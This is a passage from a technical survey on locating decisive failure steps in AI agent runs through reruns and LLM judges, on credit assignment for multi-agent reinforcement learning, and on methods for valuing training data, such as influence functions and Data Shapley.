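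Shen and colleagues measured how well their runs replayed. They reran each recorded command in a fresh copy of the environment and, after every step, compared the output and the changed files with the record. They could reconstruct 70 of 94 runs (74%) and dropped the rest, which printed values that change between executions. Their findings therefore apply only to failures in reproducible runs.

### What reruns found in real software tasks

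Shen and colleagues used 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that decide whether a fix works. Their main agent, which ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, attempted each task eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Redrawing can't locate an error in a task where the agent always fails, because no step can lower its chance of success. They therefore studied 47 failed runs on 21 tasks where the agent succeeded two to six times, using an average of 331 reruns per failed run.

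In one of these runs, the agent was fixing a bug in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. At step 6 it searched for a file and started looking at the wrong part of the program. The search looked harmless, but 9 of 32 reruns from just before this step succeeded, and none of 32 from just after it did. In most runs (35 of 47), the largest drop in the success rate likewise came at or before the agent's first edit.

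In 17 of the 47 runs, one step accounted for at least half of the loss in the agent's chance of success, but in the other 30 the loss was spread over several steps. Even with the full set of reruns, the method identifies the exact decisive step only 28% of the time in simulations based on the measured success rates. Shen and colleagues put more trust in the *point of no return*, the step from which the chance of success stays below 15% with 95% confidence. They found one in every run.

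Four language-model judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) also read the transcripts and tried to identify the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps the judges picked, the agent's chance of success did not drop. The two GPT-6 judges also found mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Results were similar with a smaller agent, where 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step.

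The judges may still have been right about which steps were mistakes. The drops compare each step with what the same agent usually does, so a mistake it nearly always makes would produce no drop. But the judges' answers were little use for deciding where to restart. Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting when a fresh attempt had clearly better odds would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge picked would lower it by 3 to 8 points. When they ran 240 real restarts at the points their method chose, 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the runs had continued.

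Each rerun had only the steps remaining from the original limit of 100, so part of a drop may reflect having fewer steps left. Shen and colleagues repeated ten of the analyses with the full limit, and the decisive step moved by more than three steps in four of them.

### How judges score on benchmarks

Early judges that read transcripts could rarely name the exact step that made a run fail. Shah puts their best accuracy at about 14% on Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs. Much of the difficulty came from the length of the runs. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of them have at most ten turns, while the other 58 average 52. Wang and colleagues report that accuracy fell from around 15% on runs of ten steps to almost zero on runs of nearly 100.

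*Who&When Pro* (2026), by Liu, Xi and colleagues, is a much larger successor with 12,326 failed runs. Its builders exactly replay the beginning of a successful run, inject an error and let the agent continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), they keep only the runs where the injected error turned success into failure. The labels therefore come from actually running a but-for test rather than from an annotator's opinion.

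In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three judges on 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. These scores are far above 14%, but the two benchmarks are too different to tell how much the judges have improved.

The injected errors are also easy to spot without understanding the run. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier on the words of single steps, without the task or the rest of the run. It found every error in the 311 runs, and 95% of the errors in 3,276 runs by another agent. In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the injected error in all but one case. Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when extra reasoning followed the error. A high score on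 this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge can debug an ordinary failure.

Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes injected errors with failures that agents produced by themselves. Xu and Gao's results show how much the mix matters:

| Failed runs | Classifier that sees one step's words | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Injected errors (108) | 65.7% | 48.1% |
| Natural failures (55) | 20.0% | 54.5% |
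| All (163) | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The two tie overall, but GPT-4.1 is much better on the natural failures that developers face. Part of this gap may come from the type of task, since all the coding failures in the test have injected errors.

The scoring rule can obscure differences between methods just as much when the question is which agent failed. In the benchmark Aegis, several agents may be at fault in the same run. On a measure that gives partial credit, blaming every agent in every run scores 49.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. If only the exact set of faulty agents counts, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and blaming every agent scores 1.5%.

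Hand-labelled collections of failed runs avoid the artefacts that come from injecting errors, but they are much smaller. *CatchBench* (2026) lists one with 200 failed runs and another with 204 failed runs by agents that operate a computer.

### When experts disagree about the culprit

Experts who label failed runs often disagree about which steps caused the failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced AI engineers to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

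Many of these disagreements are reasonable. In one example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another thinks starting with code was fine. They have different baselines in mind, so they place the first mistake at different steps.

In and colleagues argue that language models did badly on Who&When partly because the benchmark accepts only one answer per run. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model marked them, and compared that ranking with the experts'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the longer runs and 0.79 on the shorter ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Random guessing scored 0.13 and 0.31.

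These scores show that models pick out many of the same things as experts, but both could still be wrong about the cause. Shen and colleagues had a software engineer label steps in some of their failed runs. When they tested 10 of the labelled steps, the agent's chance of success did not drop at 5 of them.

Reruns can settle part of a dispute like the one about web search. An investigator can restore the run to the disputed step, make the agent search the web in half of the reruns and use code in the other half, and compare the success rates. If the rates are equal, the choice of strategy did not cause the failure. If web search succeeds more often, the experts may still disagree about whether the agent should have known that.

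People agree much more on whether the agent or the task was at fault. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, agreement between annotators of software tasks was 0.929, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833 agreement with the human labels. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to task defects that did not exist. It makes sense to settle this question first, since no step can be decisive if the task was impossible.

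### What a credible attribution should report

A claim that a particular step made a run fail should come with:

- **The outcome score and the exact change.** "Step 2 was decisive" is incomplete without saying whether the investigator redrew the choice or forced the right one.
- **Replay agreement.** This includes how many restorations the investigator attempted, how many matched the original, and what the comparison covered.
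- **A control with nothing changed.** The control should start from the same restored state and have the same limits on time and steps.
- **The number of reruns and a confidence interval for the difference.** With 32 reruns on each side and success rates near 30%, the margin of error is about 22 points, so a 10-point drop would be invisible. Measuring a difference to within 10 points takes about 160 reruns on each side.
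- **How many steps the investigator tested.** If none of 60 steps matters, about three will still appear to matter at the usual 5% error rate. A fresh set of reruns at the chosen step guards against this.

Sometimes an investigator can't rerun the agent, because the company hosting the model has withdrawn it or because the tools send real emails or spend real money. Simulated tools can replace the real ones if they respond in the same way. Otherwise, the investigator can still read the transcript and name the step or agent they suspect, but should say that no rerun has tested this judgement.

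## Rewarding each agent and action during training

Finding the step that made a run fail helps a developer fix it. Training requires a similar judgment for every step of thousands of runs, because reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when its credit is positive and less likely when its credit is negative. This credit assignment problem arises among one agent's actions over time and among the members of a team that share a single reward.

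The simplest method gives every action the final score. This works eventually, because useful actions turn up in more good runs than bad ones, but it is slow. GRPO, a common method for training language models, works similarly, giving every word in a run the same credit based on how the run's score compares with those of other attempts at the same question. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel et al., 2026) points out that this punishes a good search query in a failed run and rewards a wasted query in a lucky one.

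### The difference reward

If G(a) is a team's score when its agents take actions a, and cᵢ is agent i's default action, agent i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by cᵢ)

The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so if agent i changes its action and the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and G rise or fall by the same amount. Subtracting it also removes much of the variation that the other agents cause, so each agent can learn more easily from its own choices.

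In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (1999), Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer tested this on 168 simulated agents that each chose one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with x visitors added x × e^(−x/6) to the team's score. This amount is highest with six visitors and almost zero when the bar is packed. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

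| Each agent's reward | Team score in a typical run, week 2,000 |
|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 |
| The whole team's score | 6.01 |
| An equal share of its night's score | 3.25 |

Agents rewarded with the whole team's score also found the best arrangement, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given the difference reward.

Equal shares did worst, although they sound fairest, because they can reward an agent for a move that lowers the team's score. In the best arrangement, an agent on the packed night gets almost no reward. By the scoring formula, moving to a good night would raise its equal share to 0.31 but lower the team's score by 0.03. When many agents make that move, every night becomes overcrowded. The difference reward gives the same move −0.03, so the agents stay where they are.

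### Two agents and two buttons

The difference reward would be a strange way to divide credit among those agents, though. In the best arrangement, 132 of them receive about 0 and the other 36 receive about 0.03 each, for a total of only 1.2 out of a team score of 13.

In a smaller invented example, two agents, A and B, each have a button, and a door opens if at least one of them presses. An open door scores 1, and both agents press. As in the two-document case, neither passes the but-for test, so each difference reward is 1 − 1 = 0, while each Shapley value is 1/2. Half each would be a reasonable way to divide a prize, and *Shapley-Coop* (2025) uses Shapley values in this way to settle payments among self-interested language-model agents.

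Now suppose each press costs the team 0.1, and the default action is not to press:

| Who presses | Team score | Difference rewards (A, B) | Shapley values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | −0.1, −0.1 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| Only A | 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When both agents press, B could raise the team's score by stopping. Stopping would raise B's difference reward from −0.1 to 0 but cut its Shapley value from 0.4 to 0. An agent that learned from these Shapley values would keep pressing even when the team doesn't need it to. Half the weight in B's Shapley value goes to the order in which B presses before A. That order is relevant to how much B contributed, but not to what B should do next when A is already pressing.

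A marginal reward can therefore be right for guiding one agent's next change but wrong for dividing credit. In the free-button version, both agents get zero. If a developer concluded that neither was useful and removed both, the door would stay closed.

Even as a guide, the difference reward depends on the other agents staying as they are. If A and B both respond to the −0.1 at once, both stop pressing and the score falls to 0. Pressing would now earn either of them 0.9, so both start again. The score alternates between 0.8 and 0, averaging 0.4, although it would be 0.9 if only one of them pressed. Wolpert and colleagues' guarantee covers changes by one agent at a time, and they say explicitly that it does not cover simultaneous changes by several agents.

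Training usually changes probabilities gradually, which helps. If A presses with probability q, pressing is worth 0.9 − q to B, so B should press more when q is below 0.9 and less when it is above. Any small difference between the agents then grows until one always presses and the other never does. But if they share a network and receive identical inputs, no difference can appear, and both end up pressing 90% of the time, for an average score of 0.81. Giving each agent its own role or ID, or updating them in turns, lets one learn to press while the other learns not to.

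### Comparing an agent with its own usual behaviour

The difference reward needs a default action, and it is often unclear what that should be. COMA, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, uses the average over the actions the agent might have taken instead:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′) × Q(s, a with agent i's action replaced by a′)

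Here Q(s, a) is the expected future score after the team takes actions a in situation s, and πᵢ(a′) is the probability that agent i would have chosen a′. The result is the agent's advantage. Suppose the buttons are free and B presses half the time. If A has not pressed, B's advantage is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for pressing and −0.5 for not pressing. If A has pressed, B's advantage is 0 whether or not B presses.

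Subtracting this average does not bias the training. The average is the same whichever action agent i took, so subtracting it pushes the probabilities of all that agent's actions in the same direction. Because those probabilities must still add up to 1, the pushes cancel on average.

COMA doesn't rerun anything. A second network, the critic, sees the whole situation during training and estimates Q. Foerster and colleagues tested the method on small battles in the video game StarCraft, in which each unit chose its own actions and could see only as far as it could shoot. For comparison, they trained another version with a central critic that subtracted the expected score of the situation, without holding the other units' actions fixed:

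| Battle | COMA wins | Comparison wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% |
| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% |

COMA learned better than the alternatives in all four battles, but in the last one a simple hand-written strategy won 63% of the time, more often than COMA did.

### Separating an action from luck

An agent may also get credit for something it did not affect. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football badly but whose team wins because her new teammate Megan is excellent. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1. If Alice expected an even match, the result is 1 better than expected, and training reinforces her mistakes. But if we learn from the match how good Megan is, and teams with Megan win 95% of the time, the expected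 score becomes 0.9 and Alice's credit falls to 0.1.

Their method learns to extract facts like Megan's skill from the rest of the run. An action's credit is

G − V(x, Φ)

where G is the total reward that followed, x is what the agent knew when it acted, Φ is the information that emerged later, and V is the score to expect given both. Φ must reveal nothing about which action the agent took. Otherwise V could take the action's own effect into account, and the credit for a good action would shrink towards 0. To prevent this, Mesnard and colleagues train another network to guess the action from Φ, and penalise Φ for anything that improves the guess.

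In the main test, an agent can pick up a key in one room, collect ten apples in the next and use the key to open a door in the last. Opening the door earns a reward of 1, but picking up the key earns no immediate reward. In the harder version, apples are worth either 1 or 10 at random, which makes it difficult to detect the key's effect on the total reward. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps before it opened the door 80% of the time, while the new method solved the task quickly and consistently. Both methods solved the version in which apples were always worth 1.

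Developers who can rerun an agent can hold luck fixed directly. Surio and colleagues train search agents by going back to one decision, making a different choice and reusing the same random numbers for everything the agent writes in later turns. Suppose one search query leads to a correct answer 55% of the time and another 45%. If we try each once with independent luck, the worse query wins about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45) and the better one about 30%. With perfectly shared luck, the better query wins 10% of the time, the two runs agree the other 90%, and the worse query never wins.

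In practice, reruns never share their randomness perfectly, because a different query changes what the agent reads next. To measure how much sharing helped, Surio and colleagues compared the credit assigned to 1,036 decisions with estimates from 128 reruns of each. Among decisions with more than a negligible effect, GRPO's credit had the wrong sign 31.8% of the time. This error rate fell to 21.7% when credit came from reruns with independent randomness, and to 6.9% when the reruns shared randomness.

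On seven question-answering benchmarks, a model with 3 billion parameters averaged 37.4% after training with GRPO, 40.3% with independent luck and 42.7% with shared luck. The last two methods generated 70% more text than GRPO because of the reruns, but doubling GRPO's number of attempts raised its score by only 0.7 points. The method works best with tools that always return the same result for the same request, such as a search over a fixed set of documents. With less predictable tools, the credit is noisier but still right on average.

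### Training teams of language models

When language models in a team share one reward, a model that contributes nothing still gets rewarded whenever the others succeed. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, study a Thinker that writes out its reasoning and a Solver that gives the final answer. They reward the Thinker with the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it works alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets 0.

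On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, this method beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. On AMC23, another mathematics benchmark, three of the models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the evidence that the method helps is fairly weak.

*The Trace Is the State* points out that removing an agent makes later agents read an empty message they would rarely see otherwise, so the comparison measures the value of the agent's presence rather than that of the particular message it wrote. A Thinker may be useful overall and still have written an unusually bad message in a particular run.

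The paper's own method, C3, goes back to one message, samples alternatives from the same agent and lets the team finish from each. A message's credit is its average score minus the average for the other alternatives. With four continuations per alternative, C3's rankings correlated at 0.69 with rankings based on 16 fresh continuations. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 correlated at 0.73, so C3 was close to the best achievable on this measure. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29.

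The researchers then trained a two-model team in three ways, with eight runs per problem each time. Accuracy on MATH500 was 82.8% with C3, 74.5% when every message got the same score and 69.3% with a critic. Executing the alternatives clearly worked better here than predicting them, though *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that C3 needs more computation as the length of the run and the number of messages increase.

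### Shapley values as rewards

A different baseline can fix the problem that the button example shows with training on Shapley values. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) divide credit among one agent's actions over time, and replace each removed action with a new one sampled from the agent's current behaviour. In the button example, B's Shapley value would then be calculated by replacing A's removed action with A's usual behaviour instead of assuming that A never presses, so B would have the right incentive on average. They prove that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

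One of their tests lasts 100 steps. The first action leads either to a game of skill, where the last action decides the reward, or to a game of luck, where a coin toss decides it. Their method correctly gives the last action no credit in the game of luck. With no other randomness, several older methods learned the task as well or better. When the researchers added random noise to every reward, their method outperformed all the others.

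It was less efficient in a task where one wrong action ends the run. It learned from fewer real runs, but it needed 16 simulated runs for each real one, so it did not reduce the total amount of simulation.

The choice of baseline also changes which actions get credit. In a small maze, an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Nearly all its steps get similar credit when the baseline is random behaviour, but the steps after the door get almost none when the baseline is an agent that already walks towards the goal.

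Other researchers have used Shapley values to train teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports scores 14% higher on average than those of other multi-agent methods. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) splits the credit when several models share a finding, but holds each model responsible for its own wrong claims.

### Signs of bad credit

An idle agent that still collects rewards is the easiest problem to find. We can test for one by removing an agent's messages and checking whether the score falls. When Li, Tian and colleagues removed the trained Thinker agent, accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Solver agent was using its messages. If the score does not fall, the agent may be idle or another agent may be backing it up. Removing both agents' messages together will show which.

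When credit estimates have high variance, calculating the same credit twice from separate reruns can give very different results. *The Trace Is the State* repeated the calculation for the first message in several workflows. The two rankings of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. In the longest chain, the credit was almost pure noise, mainly because it hardly mattered which alternative the first agent wrote. Extra reruns would reduce the noise, but that agent may have little to learn.

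To check whether training rewards luck, we can look at the credit given to actions that could not have affected the outcome, such as anything the agent did after a coin toss had decided the result. This credit should average 0. If actions that clearly matter also get credit close to 0, the baseline may contain information about the action. Mesnard and colleagues saw this problem when they weakened the penalty that keeps such information out, and their agent's performance dropped sharply.

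## Measuring what training data contributed

Developers may also want to assign credit to the data a model learned from, either to explain one output or to price a whole collection. There are four steps:

1. **Choose the quantity to explain**, such as the probability that a chatbot states a particular wrong dose, or its accuracy on a set of test questions.
2. **Choose the items**, which can be single documents, clusters of similar documents or everything from one owner.
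3. **Estimate what each item contributed.**
4. **Check some of the estimates** by retraining without those items.

The first choice matters a lot, because data has no fixed value. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) valued patient records from 22 UK health centres for predicting three kinds of cancer. Nottingham's records had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. In the population as a whole, older people were more likely to be diagnosed, but in Nottingham diagnosed and healthy patients were about the same age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that the model therefore learned the wrong relationship between age and diagnosis from Nottingham's records.

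### Leave-one-out values

The leave-one-out value is the but-for test applied to a training item. If U(N) is the score of a model trained on the full dataset N, the value of item i is

U(N) − U(N without i)

If the score is accuracy, a positive value means the item helped. Measuring the value directly takes at least one retraining per item, so a million documents would take at least a million retrainings.

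### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) estimates leave-one-out values without retraining. An influence function measures how a trained model would change if the weight of one training item changed slightly. Let L(z, θ) be the loss (the size of the error) on item z when the model's parameters are θ, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all n training items.

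1. Training finds the parameters θ̂ with the lowest average loss, where the slope is zero: ∇R(θ̂) = 0.
2. Give item z a small extra weight ε. The best parameters move to θ̂ + Δ, where ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. If ε is small, Δ is small too, and ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of R, which describe how sharply the loss curves. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
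4. Solving for Δ gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. Each item has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The parameters then change by about (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
6. Multiplying by the slope of the loss on a test example gives the change in that loss: (1/n)∇L(test, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

If the result is positive, removing z would increase the test loss, so z was helping.

Suppose a model learns a single number, the average of 100 recorded doses. The average is 5 mg, but one record contains a typo of 50 mg. With the loss ½(θ − z)², H is 1 and the slope for the typo is 5 − 50 = −45. The formula predicts that removing the typo will lower the average by 0.45 mg, and the actual drop is 0.4545 mg. Koh and Liang also derive a version for correcting an item instead of deleting it, and correction is often the more useful baseline.

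For a model with p parameters, building and inverting H takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, which is far too many for a neural network. Koh and Liang avoid this by directly approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test example's slope, so the number of operations needed to score every item grows only in proportion to np.

Their estimates closely matched real retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential items. They continued training this network from its existing parameters instead of starting again, which made the test easier.

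Influence functions can help find errors that are hard to see from a model's weights. Koh and Liang removed most of the children from a training set of diabetic patients, then trained a model to predict which patients would return to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, so the model made many mistakes about children. The model's weight for "child" did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when Koh and Liang traced one mistaken prediction back to the training data, those four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

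### What influence means in a large network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neural networks generally meet neither condition. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that influence functions in neural networks instead approximate the *proximal Bregman response function*, a result it credits to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). This function describes roughly how the finished model would respond if we changed the weight of one item while keeping the model's parameters and its other predictions close to what they were.

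A high score therefore means that the finished model is sensitive to a document, but it does not directly predict what a model trained without the document would do. For example, the page from which a chatbot learned a dose may score high even if the chatbot would otherwise have learned it from another page.

In the most direct recent test on language models, *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, using 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They tested three influence methods on grammar and factual knowledge. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, and the kind of relevance varied between settings. An investigator looking for the source of a false claim may therefore find that the top-ranked document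 does not contain it.

The ranking also depends on technical choices. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) finds that a language model's middle attention layers often give more reliable influence estimates than its first layer, which earlier work had favoured. Two analysts using the same method on the same model could therefore name different documents if they chose different layers.

### Scoring the estimates

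One way to score an attribution method is to remove individual items, retrain, and correlate the real changes with the predicted ones. But removing one document usually changes a large model so little that random variation hides the effect.

A common alternative is to train several models on random halves of the data. For each model, we add up the scores of the items it was trained on. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between these totals and the strength of the models' outputs. But we learn little from this test about facts repeated in many documents. If ten documents state a fact, a random half of the data will contain at least one of them about 99.9% of the time, so we almost never see what happens without the fact.

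A more practical check for a single output is to remove the top-ranked documents, retrain, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of random documents. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* proposes a score that needs no retraining, the *noise detection rate*, which tests whether a method can find bad training examples. This score is useful evidence for cleaning data, but a method can be good at finding bad labels and still be wrong about where a particular answer came from.

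### Averaging over many training sets

The leave-one-out value compares only two training sets, the full one and the same one without a given item. Other methods use many smaller sets, which may not include the item's duplicates.

Datamodels are formulas that predict a model's output from a list of its training items. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) groups them with other substitutes for retraining that take less compute. To fit a datamodel, we train many models on random subsets of the data, record the output we care about, and find the item weights that best predict it. In the two-document case, where either document is enough to produce the error, each gets a weight of 1/2 and the constant term is 1/4 if all four subsets are equally common. The fitted formula then predicts 1.25 errors when both documents are present, because a sum of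 weights can't capture this redundancy.

Data Shapley is the Shapley value with training items as the contributors and the trained model's score as the outcome. Calculating it exactly for n items would require training on all 2ⁿ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou instead put the items in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition and record the change in the score. They stop early when the score is close to that of the full dataset, then repeat with new orders. With 1,000 items and 1,000 orders, this could still take a million trainings.

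The averaging improves the results. When Ghorbani and Zou added wrong labels to three datasets, they found the errors fastest by checking the items with the lowest Shapley values first. Using leave-one-out values instead worked reasonably well for one of the three models but was little better than checking in random order for the other two.

*Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces retraining by considering only the items that can affect a particular prediction. This works well for methods such as nearest neighbours, where a prediction depends on a few similar examples. It is less promising for large language models, where every document can affect the shared parameters.

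Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, propose the Banzhaf value, which is an item's average marginal contribution over all subsets of the other items, with every subset counting equally:

βᵢ = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [U(S with i) − U(S)]

The main practical advantage of the Banzhaf value is that one set of trained models is enough to estimate it for every item. We train models on random subsets of the data, then subtract the average score of the models trained without an item from the average score of those trained with it. The number of trainings needed to keep every item's error below a chosen limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The drawback is that Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total score, which matters for dividing money but not for finding bad data.

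### Valuing data within one run

Retraining-based values describe an item's average contribution to models trained in a certain way, rather than its contribution to the particular model a company has released. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, address this by dividing credit at each training step.

A training step adjusts the parameters using a small batch of items. In-Run Data Shapley asks how much the loss on chosen validation examples would have changed if that step had used only some of the batch. Each item gets its Shapley share of the change, and its total value is the sum over all steps. To a first approximation, the improvement from item z at step t is

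ηₜ ∇L(validation, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

where ηₜ is the size of the step. The product is positive when the change that helps the model learn z also helps it with the validation example. A second-order version adds a term for overlap between z and the rest of the batch, which reduces the credit for an item when the batch contains similar ones.

This method tests a different counterfactual from retraining. Each step starts from the parameters the real run had reached, so the method leaves out how an item's absence would have changed later steps. If the model would have learned the same fact from a duplicate an hour later, the method still credits the first copy for its effect at the time.

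When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on an A100 GPU, the first-order version added almost nothing to the training time, and the second-order version roughly doubled it. About 16% of the items in a large, already filtered text collection had negative second-order scores. After these items were removed, a retrained model needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This is strong evidence that the scores are useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't show that each score is correct.

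They also tested whether the method could connect a text to related training data with different wording. In one test, the texts were on a similar topic to a Wikipedia article about a musician. On average, the method ranked that article about 142nd of 320,000 training items, while influence functions ranked it 292nd and word matching ranked it about 20,900th. These ranks do not show that any text would have been different without the article.

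The developer must have the validation examples ready before training starts, or save copies of the model during training and approximate the values later. The method is designed for stochastic gradient descent, a simple form of training. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the method does not extend directly to Adam, a popular alternative.

| Method | What it measures | Cost |
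|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Change when one item is missing from the full set | At least one retraining per item |
| Influence function | Response of the finished model to a small change in an item's weight | No retraining, but needs slopes for every item and an approximation of H⁻¹ |
| Datamodel | An item's weight in a formula that predicts the output | Many trainings, shared by all items |
| Data Shapley | Average contribution over random orders | Up to one training per item for every order |
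| Data Banzhaf | Average contribution over all subsets | Many trainings, shared by all items |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Sum of contributions at each step of one run | One training run, taking up to about twice as long |

### Why duplicates break the scores

Redundancy is the most serious problem for all of these methods, because the value of a document depends on what else is in the training set. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) studies a simple setting in which the data falls into groups of interchangeable items, and one item is enough to teach the model everything in its group. If every group has at least two items, every leave-one-out value is 0. If learning a group is worth ρ and the group has m items, each item's Shapley value is ρ/m.

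Shapley values are a sensible way to divide credit for the full dataset, but they can be a poor guide to which items to keep. Suppose a chatbot needs to answer questions about drugs A, B and C. Each drug has its own two documents, and either one is enough to answer questions about it. Answers about A are worth 1.2, those about B 1.1 and those about C 1.

| Documents | Leave-one-out value, each | Shapley value, each |
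|---|---|---|
| Two about drug A | 0 | 0.60 |
| Two about drug B | 0 | 0.55 |
| Two about drug C | 0 | 0.50 |

If there is room for only three documents, choosing those with the highest Shapley values gives both documents about A and one about B, for a total of 2.3. Three documents chosen at random would average 2.64, because each drug has an 80% chance of being covered. A greedy method, which recalculates the values after every choice, does best, with a total of 3.3. Once it has chosen one document about A, the other adds nothing, so it chooses one about B and then one about C.

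Banzhaf values would lead to the same mistake as Shapley values here, since the two are identical when there are only two copies. More accurate scores wouldn't help either, because the scores in the table are already exact. A fixed list of scores can't show that two good documents are good for the same reason.

Bai and Zhi found the same problem in a simulation with ten groups and room for ten items. The ten items with the highest Shapley values covered only 6.0 groups on average, while a greedy method covered 9.7. The resulting accuracy was 61.5% for Shapley and 89.5% for the greedy method, compared with 60.1% for random selection and 26.3% for leave-one-out values. With room for 50 items, the difference between Shapley and the greedy method shrank to about two percentage points. When Bai and Zhi added enough noise that the items in each group were no longer redundant, the greedy method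 lost its advantage over the selection score they compared it with.

Real images gave similar results. Bai and Zhi used a fast form of Data Shapley to choose ten images from CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten categories. The chosen images covered an average of 5.3 categories and gave 43.3% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for random images. Choosing the highest-scoring image from each category raised accuracy to 68.2%, and a greedy method reached 77.9%.

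Choosing the same number of items from each group is therefore an easy fix when labels identify the groups. Without such labels, the selector needs some measure of similarity, and it fails if that measure misses the groups that matter. Bai and Zhi's guarantee also requires groups of equal size. If nine groups have one item each and a tenth has 91, scores that favour rare items can work very well.

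### Why the scores change between runs

Training involves randomness, such as the order of the data, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, report that the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. In one test, they changed only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. The first image had a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later.

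Random variation can make a helpful removal look harmful. Suppose removing a document raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average, but accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. If we compare one run trained with the document to one trained without it, the removal will appear to lower accuracy about 41% of the time. Measuring the effect to within 0.1 points would take about 70 runs of each kind.

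Wang and Jia measured this instability by valuing 20 images in five training runs. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. They also proved that the Banzhaf value tolerates more noise than any other value in a broad class that includes the other two. But a stable ranking can still be wrong. In their tests of finding mislabelled data, Banzhaf scored best on only 6 of 13 datasets, and Shapley clearly beat it on some of the others.

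Averaging over runs does not fully settle which item matters more. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful items. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten, so the average gain is the same. A developer who will retrain once may prefer to remove the first item because the gain is reliable, while one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

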